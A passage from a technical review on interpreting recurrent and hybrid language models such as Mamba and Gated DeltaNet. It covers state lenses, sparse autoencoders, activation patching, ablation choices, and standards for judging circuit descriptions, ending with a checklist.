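| Granite-4.0-H (IBM) | 36, Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H (NVIDIA) | 24, Mamba-2 | 4 |

Moonshot's Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are hybrids too. Researchers who look only at attention in any of these models miss most of the layers that move information between tokens.

### Two places to look

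A recurrent language model holds information in its residual stream and its recurrent states. The residual stream is a vector for the current token that each layer reads from and adds to. Each recurrent state belongs to one layer and passes from one token to the next. A layer can copy information from the residual stream into its state and add it back many tokens later.

In recent models the state is a matrix that works as a memory of key–value pairs. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, give the basic form:

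S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The layer computes a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t from the current token. It adds the key-value pair to the state, then reads the state with the query. If all keys are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, reading with a key returns exactly its value.

When keys overlap, reading with one also returns part of what was stored under the others. Suppose the values are single numbers, and the layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 10 under (0.6, 0.8). The state is then (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8), and reading with the second key returns 13 instead of 10. The delta rule, which DeltaNet and its successors use, first reads what the state returns for the new key and writes only the difference between that and the new value. Here it reads 3 and writes 7, so the state becomes (9.2, 5.6) and the second key returns exactly 10. Writing a new pair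 can still change what older keys return, and here the first key returns 9.2 instead of 5.

Mamba-2 doesn't make this correction. It shrinks the whole state a little and adds the new pair. Gated DeltaNet does both.

### How a trained Mamba recalls a pair

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a small Mamba uses such a memory. Their task presents pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and later repeats a key, such as B, after which the model has to output 3. They propose this circuit:

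1. A short convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens, joins each token to the one before it. At "3", the layer therefore has both B and 3.
2. The layer adds this pair to the state, using the earlier token, B, as the key.
3. When B appears again, it becomes the query. The state returns every stored pair in proportion to how well its key matches B.
4. The output weights keep only the later token of the pair, which is 3.

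If every token had its own perpendicular direction, the model would retrieve only the matching pair, but this would take as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The model instead uses lower-dimensional vectors that are only nearly perpendicular. Each wrong pair then adds a small error, and errors with opposite signs partly cancel. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, which also stores items under shortened codes.

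They derived how often the circuit should succeed:

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (an + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Here D is the length of a token's vector, N is the state size per channel, n is the number of pairs and V is the vocabulary size. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x, and a is 1 for a single question and about 1.25 for many. With 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens and N = 16, the formula gives 61% for D = 32 and 97% for D = 64. The memory a model needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only logarithmically with vocabulary size.

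To check the circuit, they multiplied the trained weights into products that stay the same when the coordinates rotate. In a linear Mamba, these products matched the query only against the earlier token of each stored pair and output only the later token, as the circuit requires. When they converted the state back into vocabulary coordinates, they found a table of the pairs in the prompt. A stripped-down model with only the convolution and the state recalled almost perfectly, but it failed completely without the convolution.

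The theory covers a simplified Mamba without gates or nonlinearities. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after the researchers roughly halved the value of a to fit the results. They reported the best of several training runs, so the formula predicts what a model can learn rather than what it usually learns. Pretrained Mamba-2 models matched the theory only qualitatively. Their recall fell as the number of pairs grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

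### What carried over from transformers

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers began with methods designed for transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV:

- **Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream, the average difference between examples with and without some behaviour. In Mamba it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer.
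- **The tuned lens** trains a linear map for each layer that turns the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved with depth, as in transformers.
- **Probes** read the correct answer from models trained to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". The probes worked on these prompts even though the researchers had trained them only on prompts that mentioned "Alice".

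They also steered the recurrent state directly. This worked, but combining it with ordinary steering added little. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state.

Other researchers in 2024 looked for mechanisms inside Mamba. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task that researchers had already traced in the transformer GPT-2. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau looked for the parts of Mamba that recall facts. Hidden attention and MambaLRP, two methods from the same year, attribute outputs to earlier tokens.

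Most of these methods don't show what the state contains. In November 2026, the open questions listed by Barez and colleagues still included how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Later methods examine the state itself.

### A lens for the state

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens for transformers. It measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averages this effect over many texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's output weights gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, so the lens shows which words an activation tends to make the model produce. Unlike the tuned lens, it requires no training.

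Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to Mamba's state by taking the derivative with respect to the state instead:

J_state = average of ∂(final residual stream, summed over current and later tokens) / ∂(state)

The full version includes effects that pass through the layer's later states, while a second version counts only what the layer reads out immediately. Both give results in the same coordinates as the lens for the residual stream, so either result can be added to that lens's reading.

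They tested the lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" should make the model think of Seattle before it answers "Canada". The six task families were multi-step questions, mappings between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association and typo correction. For each concept, they took its best rank at any layer. A lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first and 0 if it never places it in the top 100. These are the scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters:

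| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The last column is a control. The state contains many more numbers than the residual stream, which might give its lens an unfair advantage. Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates in a fixed way before applying the lens, keeping all the numbers but putting them in the wrong places. The scores collapsed on every task except poetry, where the unshuffled score was already low. So the lens depends on what each coordinate holds, not on the number of coordinates.

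The scores for both readings together are harder to interpret, because adding even a shuffled state to the residual stream scored higher than the residual stream alone on four of the six tasks. On order of operations, for example, the scores were 0.515 and 0.460. Some of the gain from combining the readings may therefore not come from the state's content.

The state also keeps some concepts readable for longer than the residual stream does. At one layer, the lens ranked "Seattle" first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border" and came back at the end. But when a question depended on emerald being the birthstone for May, "May" appeared in the residual stream and never reached the top 100 in the state, even though Mamba-2 answered correctly.

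### Naming a concept and reasoning with it

Wang and Reid then edited the concepts. One method, coordinate exchange, swaps the amounts of the old and new concepts. If the activation already contains more of the new concept, the swap reduces it. They therefore proposed another edit, which always pushes towards the new concept:

x + |x · a| (b − a)

Here x is the activation, and a and b are the lens directions for the old and new concepts. One test asked the model to name something, such as a country, and checked whether the new concept entered its top five predictions. Another asked a question that depended on the concept, and checked for the answer that would follow from the new one. The success rates for the new edit were:

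| What they edited | Mamba-2, names concept | Mamba-2, answers question | Mamba-3, names concept | Mamba-3, answers question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 87% | 13% | 98% | 0% |
| State | 77% | 2% | 91% | 18% |
| Both | 99% | 7% | 93% | 0% |

When the edit replaced Einstein with Newton and the question asked for a first name, the models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". When Wang and Reid edited both places, Mamba-3 named the edited concept this way on 74 of 90 questions.

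They don't know why this happens. The new concept may crowd out the answer, conflict with the prompt or damage the relation in the question, or the repeated edits may add up to too large a change. The way they chose the directions may also contribute. The lens finds directions by their average effect on the output, so pushing along them makes the model say the word, but later layers may read a different direction when they use the concept to find an answer. Weak models are also part of the problem, since Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit.

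Another result gives a stronger reason not to treat these readings as roles. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state throughout its middle layers, and all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The probes on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model gave a similar result.

### A dictionary of writes

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained one on Mamba's residual stream. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained one on the matrix-valued state of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each entry in this dictionary pairs one key direction with one value direction, as the model's own writes to the state do, so Young could replace a write with a dictionary entry and let the model continue.

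The test compares the model's predictions after this replacement with its normal predictions. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the entry changed the predictions less than deleting the write did, while random entries changed them more than deletion did. On Mamba-2, where the entries have a different form, the entry did better than deletion at 88.1% of positions. Doing better than deletion is a fairly low standard.

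Young also derived how much an added entry should change the score of a later word:

change in score ≈ (decay since the write) × (match with the later query) × (match with the word's output weights)

These are the write, transfer and read of a linear state, expressed for a single entry. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the measured effects of eight selected entries. It also gave a direction to write to make the model produce a chosen word. For words initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, writing this direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the usual size, made the word appear in every continuation, up from a third.

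The dictionary is less reliable. Some entries have recognisable triggers, such as punctuation next to the numbers in a list, but fewer than 1% had a close match when Young repeated the training from another random start. A label for an entry therefore applies only to one training run of the autoencoder. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, replacement did no better than deletion, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately. Accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that individual entries can stand in for individual writes.

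### A proposed bottleneck

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for places where Mamba passes too much information through too few directions. They used hidden attention to weight the tokens and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition to compute statistics for each layer. This is a rare use of parameter decomposition on a recurrent model, but they didn't use it to identify what individual components do.

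In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, ablating layer 20 changed the predictions hundreds of times more than ablating either neighbouring layer. The researchers then selected activations in that layer that varied strongly with the model's step size, which controls how much each token updates the state, and multiplied most of them by 2 or 5. They report that this improved seven models by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks.

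The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weak. The selection included 668 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces. The paper reports its largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its comparison of layers shows 72.5% accuracy on that test both with and without amplification at layer 20. The same amplification in nearby layers reduced accuracy to between 59% and 69%, so it does less harm at layer 20.

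They also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on several long-context benchmarks. But they made seven changes at once without testing them separately, so we can't tell whether removing the bottleneck caused the improvement. The inputs in these tests were also short, at 100 to 1,000 tokens.

### What recurrent layers do in a hybrid

Attention in a hybrid model can look up earlier tokens, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether the recurrent layers still matter for recall. They gave models eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 is the first attention layer that retrieves the answer. They studied the three recurrent layers just before it in two ways.

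When they removed the output of these layers, the share of layer 19's attention on the right pair fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers compensated and the model still answered every question correctly. When they instead replaced the output at the final token with the output from a prompt about a different key, the model answered that other question in 99% of cases. These layers therefore determine what the model looks up, although ablation alone would have suggested that they were dispensable.

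Copying only the recurrent state of these layers, and letting the model process its own final token, worked equally often. Replacing the layers' input at that token but not their state never worked. So the state holds the key that the question is about, and the layers turn that key into the query that attention uses.

This role also carried over between model families. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of Granite with those from Qwen, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' coordinates. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 18% when they disabled the recurrent part of the inserted layers. The reverse swap reached only 46%, perhaps because Granite splits this role between two groups of layers with attention in between.

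Kale and colleagues studied questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a model has to find "Alice" before it can find "office". They copied the residual stream at the final token into a second story, in which Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. Bob's sentence has the same position as Alice's had in the first story. The word that becomes more likely shows what the vector carried:

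| Word that gains | What the vector carried |
|---|---|
| Office | The finished answer |
| Garden | The name Alice, ready for another lookup |
| Kitchen | The position of a sentence |

In Nemotron-H and Granite-H, "garden" gained most just before the last attention layer, and "office" took over after it. The recurrent layers therefore carry the name forward, and attention uses it to find the place. A probe could still read the name after this step in all twelve models that Kale and colleagues tested, including those where the name no longer had any usable effect.

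Kale and colleagues tested only models that reached at least 60% accuracy, so these results describe models that can do the task. None of the several kinds of hybrid trained in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) could reliably answer two-step questions without writing out the intermediate step. The paper also points out that one can't tell from accuracy whether a recurrent layer failed to store a fact or failed to read it back. Changing the state directly can help distinguish these failures.

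Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In some hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7, so the layers in those hybrids must look up facts themselves, using the name and not the position of the sentence. Three of the seven hybrids showed no such effect, and neither a model's design nor its training explained which ones did.

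## Testing the roles and deciding when to stop

Much of the evidence for roles comes from changing part of a network's state and seeing how the output changes. The result depends on how researchers make the change, especially in a recurrent network, where every later step processes the altered state again and may undo the change or amplify it.

### Three choices in an ablation

An ablation can apply to one step or every step. It can replace a part's value with zero, the part's average, or its value from another sequence. It can also remove all of the part's activity or only what the part carries over from earlier steps.

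The bit-storing unit from the fixed-point example, here on its own, shows how these choices lead to different verdicts:

h_t = tanh(2 h_(t−1) + x_t)

As before, it settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the bit. Suppose the network's answer is the unit's sign at step 10, and three-quarters of all sequences store a positive value, so that the unit's average is about 0.48. One of these sequences is 2, 0, −0.1 and then zeros:

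| Intervention | Unit at step 10 | What an experimenter might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | |
| Zero at step 2 | −0.96 | Losing the unit reverses the answer |
| Average at step 2 | 0.96 | The unit doesn't matter |
| Value from a negative sequence at step 2 | −0.96 | The unit stores the bit |
| Zero at every step | 0 | Without the unit there is no answer |
| Average at every step | 0.48 | The unit doesn't matter for positive sequences |
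| Zero at step 1 | −0.96 | The unit matters at step 1 |
| Only the memory removed at step 1 | 0.96 | The unit's memory doesn't matter at step 1 |

Setting the unit to the average keeps it positive, and the next few steps pull it back to 0.96. Setting it to zero puts it exactly on the saddle, where the answer is determined by the input of −0.1, which the intact unit ignores. If that input had been 0.1, the unit would have recovered. The last two rows differ because the unit's value at step 1 comes entirely from the current input. At step 2 it comes entirely from memory, so removing the memory then would have the same effect as setting the unit to zero.

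In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network trained to play the video game Space Invaders. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection, but silencing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm. A plausible reason is that without its self-connection, the neuron keeps sending values that disrupt the rest of the network, whereas a silenced neuron sends nothing.

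Repair can also come from elsewhere in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that holds a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. So each hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one could not have shown.

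Someone testing a memory should ablate it at one step, at each step in turn, and then throughout. If the single-step ablations do nothing but the continuous one hurts performance, the network probably restores the value after each one. Zero is a reasonable replacement value if the part is often at zero anyway, as many ReLU units are. An average removes what distinguishes one sequence from another but leaves any default in place. A value from another sequence is best when there is a specific claim about what the part stores, because the claim can then be used to predict the new output.

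### Patching one step at a time

Activation patching uses values from another sequence to find out when a part matters:

1. Run the network on a donor sequence and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a recipient sequence that differs in one respect, such as a singular subject instead of a plural one.
3. At step s, replace the chosen part of the recipient's state with the donor's value.
4. Let the network continue with the recipient's inputs, and measure how far the output moves towards the donor's.
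5. Repeat for every s.

In an LSTM, the researcher has to decide whether to patch the hidden state, the cell or both. When a number unit holds its value behind a closed output gate, patching only the hidden state would change nothing. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs because a GRU has only one state to change.

Patching the state at step s replaces everything it has accumulated so far. To find out when the information arrived, one has to patch each step's contribution separately. *Towards Universality* (2024) did this for Mamba on sequences of the form "A B … A", where the model should predict B, using a donor sequence with a different token in place of B. The recurrent state in layer 17 mattered most, and only the contribution from the token just after B made a significant difference there. The information about B therefore enters this state one token late, possibly because of Mamba's short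 convolution.

A donor value from a different step can fail even when it has the right content. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found this in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so each pass is like a time step. The models had to start from one entity and follow a chain of relations to another. One type of model keeps the current entity at a fixed position and uses one relation per pass. When the researchers replaced a relation's state with its own state from two passes later, after the model had used it, the model skipped that relation. Accuracy at that point in the chain fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used states restored accuracy to its normal level of 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. The state therefore records both which relation it is and whether the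 model has used it.

### Swapping one variable

An interchange test swaps a single variable and leaves the rest of the state alone. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the new state as

ĥ = Q⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q h_recipient + D Q h_donor ]

Q changes the coordinates so that each variable has its own, and D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest. In the two-memory network, suppose the recipient holds a = 4 and b = 2, and the donor holds a = 1 and b = 7. Swapping a in memory coordinates gives a = 1 and b = 2, as intended. Copying the donor's unit 1 instead gives a = 5 and b = 3, values that neither sequence had.

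The test is strict when the predicted output differs from both sequences' own outputs. For example, Csordás and colleagues took the state for "X d Y c" and replaced its first and third symbols with those from "b 4 a 1". The network should then output "b d a c", which matches neither of the sequences it read.

Liang and colleagues made similar predictions. In the model that keeps the current entity at a fixed position, they inserted the donor's entity, and the model applied the recipient's next relation to it. In another type of looped transformer, each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it. They tested this model on 64 chains of 14 relations, although it had trained on at most 11. Swapping in a donor's entity at position 5 produced the predicted final answer in 73.4% of cases. A swap at position 12, which was beyond the training range, produced the predicted next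 entity in 56%. These scores support the proposed mechanism but leave many cases unexplained.

Swaps can also create states that the network never reaches by itself. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produced such departures from natural states in language models. A departure is harmless if later computation ignores it, but harmful if it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use. That route can still produce the predicted answer, so a successful swap doesn't rule out a harmful departure. Grant and colleagues suggest training the change of coordinates with a penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. In a recurrent network, it also seems sensible to check the states several steps after the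 swap, since a small departure may grow.

Two controls help show what caused a successful patch. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch with a donor that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. Any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. The paper also patches the same number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the proposed circuit.

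### Two sets of heads for one job

Even a large, well-controlled ablation effect doesn't show that researchers have found the only parts responsible. Jiang and Zhang (2026) demonstrated this for Mamba-2 in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a step size, Δ, which controls how strongly each token updates the state. In many heads, Δ is unusually large at the start of a text and at line breaks, a pattern they call the state sink.

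To find the heads responsible, they measured the input to each head's Δ at the start of a text and subtracted its average on ordinary tokens. They did the same for line breaks, punctuation and words that follow a space. A head counted as a start specialist if this difference passed a threshold only for the start. The version with 2.7 billion parameters has 254 such heads, about 5% of the total.

They measured harm in nats. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. A rise of 1 nat means this probability fell by a factor of about 2.7, and a rise of 7.3 nats means it fell by a factor of about 1,500.

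Suppressing any 254 heads might do harm, so they also suppressed 30 random sets of the same size and subtracted the average effect. They then chose a second set of 254 heads, those with the highest activation, which shared only 13 heads with the first. These are the rises in loss beyond those from random sets:

| Heads suppressed | First eight tokens after the start | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.70 | 6.79 |
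| Second set | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| The 13 shared heads | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| First set without the shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without the shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The second set did at least as much harm as the first, so someone using either probe alone could have claimed that its heads were the circuit. But the small overlap makes the two sets look more independent than they are. On the first eight tokens, the 241 heads found only by the second probe did no more harm than random ones. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first set did less harm than random heads once the shared heads were excluded. Both sets did harm without the shared heads only for line breaks in the larger model. The evidence is therefore strong that neither probe finds all the important heads, but weaker that two separate groups can each perform the whole task.

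Similar responses didn't imply similar functions either. About 35% of the larger model's heads respond to exactly two kinds of token. Their average responses to the start and to line breaks had a cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 means that two patterns point in the same direction), close to the 0.86 reached by random sets of heads with the same size and depth. Suppressing the two-response heads alone slightly improved the prediction of line breaks, by 0.87 nats, while suppressing the start specialists alone worsened it by 7.50. Suppressing both groups worsened it by 9.36, more than the 6.63 obtained by adding the separate effects. Removing one group at a time therefore missed part of what the two-response heads do.

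### The gate that the probe reads

Jiang and Zhang then intervened on the same start specialists in different ways. Altering the part of Δ that depends on the input, which is the signal the probe reads, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore matter, but apparently for reasons other than the signal used to identify them.

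Δ may still be important, because the intervention in Mamba-2 left a learned constant in place, so the heads still wrote to the state at a default rate. But suppressing a head's output removes everything it contributes, including what it computes from the current token. An ablation that erased only the heads' memory, like the one on the Sokoban network, would help show how much of the harm comes from losing stored information.

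The start specialists also matter for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. The intact model succeeded in all 30 trials but failed in all 30 without these heads. Removing one random set of heads of the same size made no difference. A stricter control suppressed the other heads with the largest average activation, and the model still retrieved the fact, so the failure wasn't simply due to removing very active heads.

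In Mamba-1, every channel has its own Δ, and Jiang and Zhang report that the same kind of probe identifies the important channels more cleanly than in Mamba-2. In the smallest model, suppressing the start specialists raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than suppressing random channels did, and in the largest the difference was 2.13 nats. They attribute the cleaner result to the separate gates, since a head with a shared gate has to handle several kinds of token. Coarser measurement alone does not explain the difference, because when they grouped Mamba-1's channels at random, the share of specialists stayed near 29%, far above Mamba-2's 5%.

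Mamba-1 is an imperfect contrast, however. Setting Δ to zero there also removes the learned constant, so it is a stronger intervention. Replacing Δ with its median changed the loss after the start by only 0.30 to 0.39 nats. On the retrieval test, suppressing other highly active channels did as much harm as suppressing the specialists, so Mamba-1 may also have more than one set that matters. Jiang and Zhang planned most of their experiments in advance but added the split between the two sets and the comparison of Δ with output during revision.

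The result is a reason to check existing labels in other networks, but not to discard them. If the shared gate is the cause, the Mamba-2 layers in hybrids such as Granite-4.0-H and Nemotron-H should show the same problem, though Jiang and Zhang tested no hybrids. LSTMs gate each unit separately, so they should be less affected. Jiang and Zhang recommend a check that takes little work, which is to find the part again with a different kind of probe and then ablate the members that only one probe found.

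### The microprocessor objection

A more general objection is that ablation can produce labels that are precise and repeatable but useless. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early games console, which engineers understand completely. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one game.

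By the usual logic, some of those 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game needs at startup and another doesn't. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for a picture, but not how the computer works.

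The objection applies directly to parts that researchers name after a task. If removing a block impairs Anti but not DM1, the block may hold an operation that only Anti needs, even if it scores well on double dissociation. The objection applies less to the number units, because Lakretz and colleagues isolated one operation and traced it through the gates. Jonas and Kording say that controlling exactly which code the chip ran would have made their lesions more informative.

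Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" because the two differ so much. His objection doesn't apply well to artificial networks, which, like chips, are fixed and fully observable.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that researchers should test their tools but prefers to do so on trained networks. If researchers already know how a system works, that knowledge can lead them to the right answer and make a method look better than it is. Lindsay would judge a method by whether new experiments confirm what it suggests.

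Fakhar and Hilgetag argue that removing one element at a time gives misleading results. They removed many combinations of neurons from their game-playing network and used Shapley values to divide the score among the neurons. The neuron whose removal on its own had done almost no harm ranked as the most important. In a few pairs, removing the second element restored what removing the first had damaged. Combined lesions give a better ranking, but a ranking doesn't show what each element does. If Jonas and Kording had removed transistors in combination, they would have learned more about which ones matter for Donkey Kong, but they still wouldn't have learned how the chip does addition.

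Lesions are also weaker evidence of necessity than they seem. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* argues that we can infer that a brain region is necessary only if the effect of damaging it is the same over time and across individuals. A trained network with fixed weights can't change by relearning a function, but its state can still recover within a sequence, and a network from another training run may do the same job differently.

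### Standards for stopping

No description of a network is ever complete, so researchers need some standard for deciding that it is good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that the field often treats hypotheses as conclusions, and they list ways to test them. Together with ARC's demand for an estimate of accuracy, these suggest five standards:

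| The description … | Suitable when someone wants to … | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts new behaviour | Know when the network will fail | Several mechanisms may predict the same failure |
| Supports edits | Change or remove stored information | The edit may act on the output without changing the reasoning |
| Permits a hand-built replacement | Show that the description includes everything later steps need | The replacement may contain more than the original did |
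| Holds across training runs | Explain how networks of this kind solve a task | One particular network may be an exception |
| Accounts for accuracy from the weights | Make claims about inputs that nobody has tested | Researchers have managed it only for tiny networks |

A description can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the number units' labels explain how the network stores number but not why it makes errors on the template sentences. Similarly, Wang and Reid's edits made Mamba output the name of a new concept but rarely made it use that concept in reasoning.

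The most convincing evidence that a decomposition can predict failures is a failure that researchers foresaw from the mechanism, such as the Sokoban network's trouble with long paths, and then fixed. Sharkey and colleagues expect an edit to work and also to compete with simpler ways of achieving the same goal. Someone who wants to remove a customer's name from a network's memory should compare the edit with retraining and check that the name can't be recovered from another part of the state.

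A claim about a kind of network can describe its algorithm or the units that carry it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites cases where the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components changed. Finding different units in a second training run therefore refutes a claim about those units, but not necessarily one about the algorithm.

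Accounting for accuracy from the weights is the only one of the five standards that doesn't rely on test inputs being representative. It would be the right standard for a network whose rare errors are very harmful, but nobody has met it even for ARC's 432-parameter network. Requiring it for every purpose would rule out nearly all the decompositions researchers can use today.

A sensible rule is to choose the purpose and the test before starting, and to stop when the remaining errors no longer affect that purpose. Despite its unlabelled channels, the Sokoban account is good enough for steering the agent's next move, but not for explaining why the agent switches between boxes.

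### A checklist for published decompositions

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers separate the variable from things that usually accompany it? | A "quotation" cell may track conversational wording |
| Did changing the part change the output? | A probe can read variables that the network doesn't use |
| Did they vary the step, the replacement value and whether they removed only memory? | Later steps can repair the damage and make an important part look idle |
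| Did they compare it with random parts of the same size, and with equally active parts? | Removing enough of any network does harm |
| Did they look for the part in a second way and ablate what the two searches don't share? | One of several important sets can pass for the only one |
| Did they remove parts in combination? | A backup can hide a part's contribution |
| Did altered states stay close to natural ones? | An edit can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use |
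| If they fitted a map or mask, did they repeat the fit with shuffled targets? | A flexible method can find structure that isn't there |
| Did they predict a specific new output, and not only damage? | A part that many operations need can look like the "Donkey Kong" part |
| Does the description explain the network's errors? | A label can be correct and still miss what causes the failures |
| Did they repeat the analysis on other training runs? | Units or dictionary entries may be peculiar to one run |
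| Did they report how much they couldn't label? | A few striking units can stand in for a network that nobody understands |
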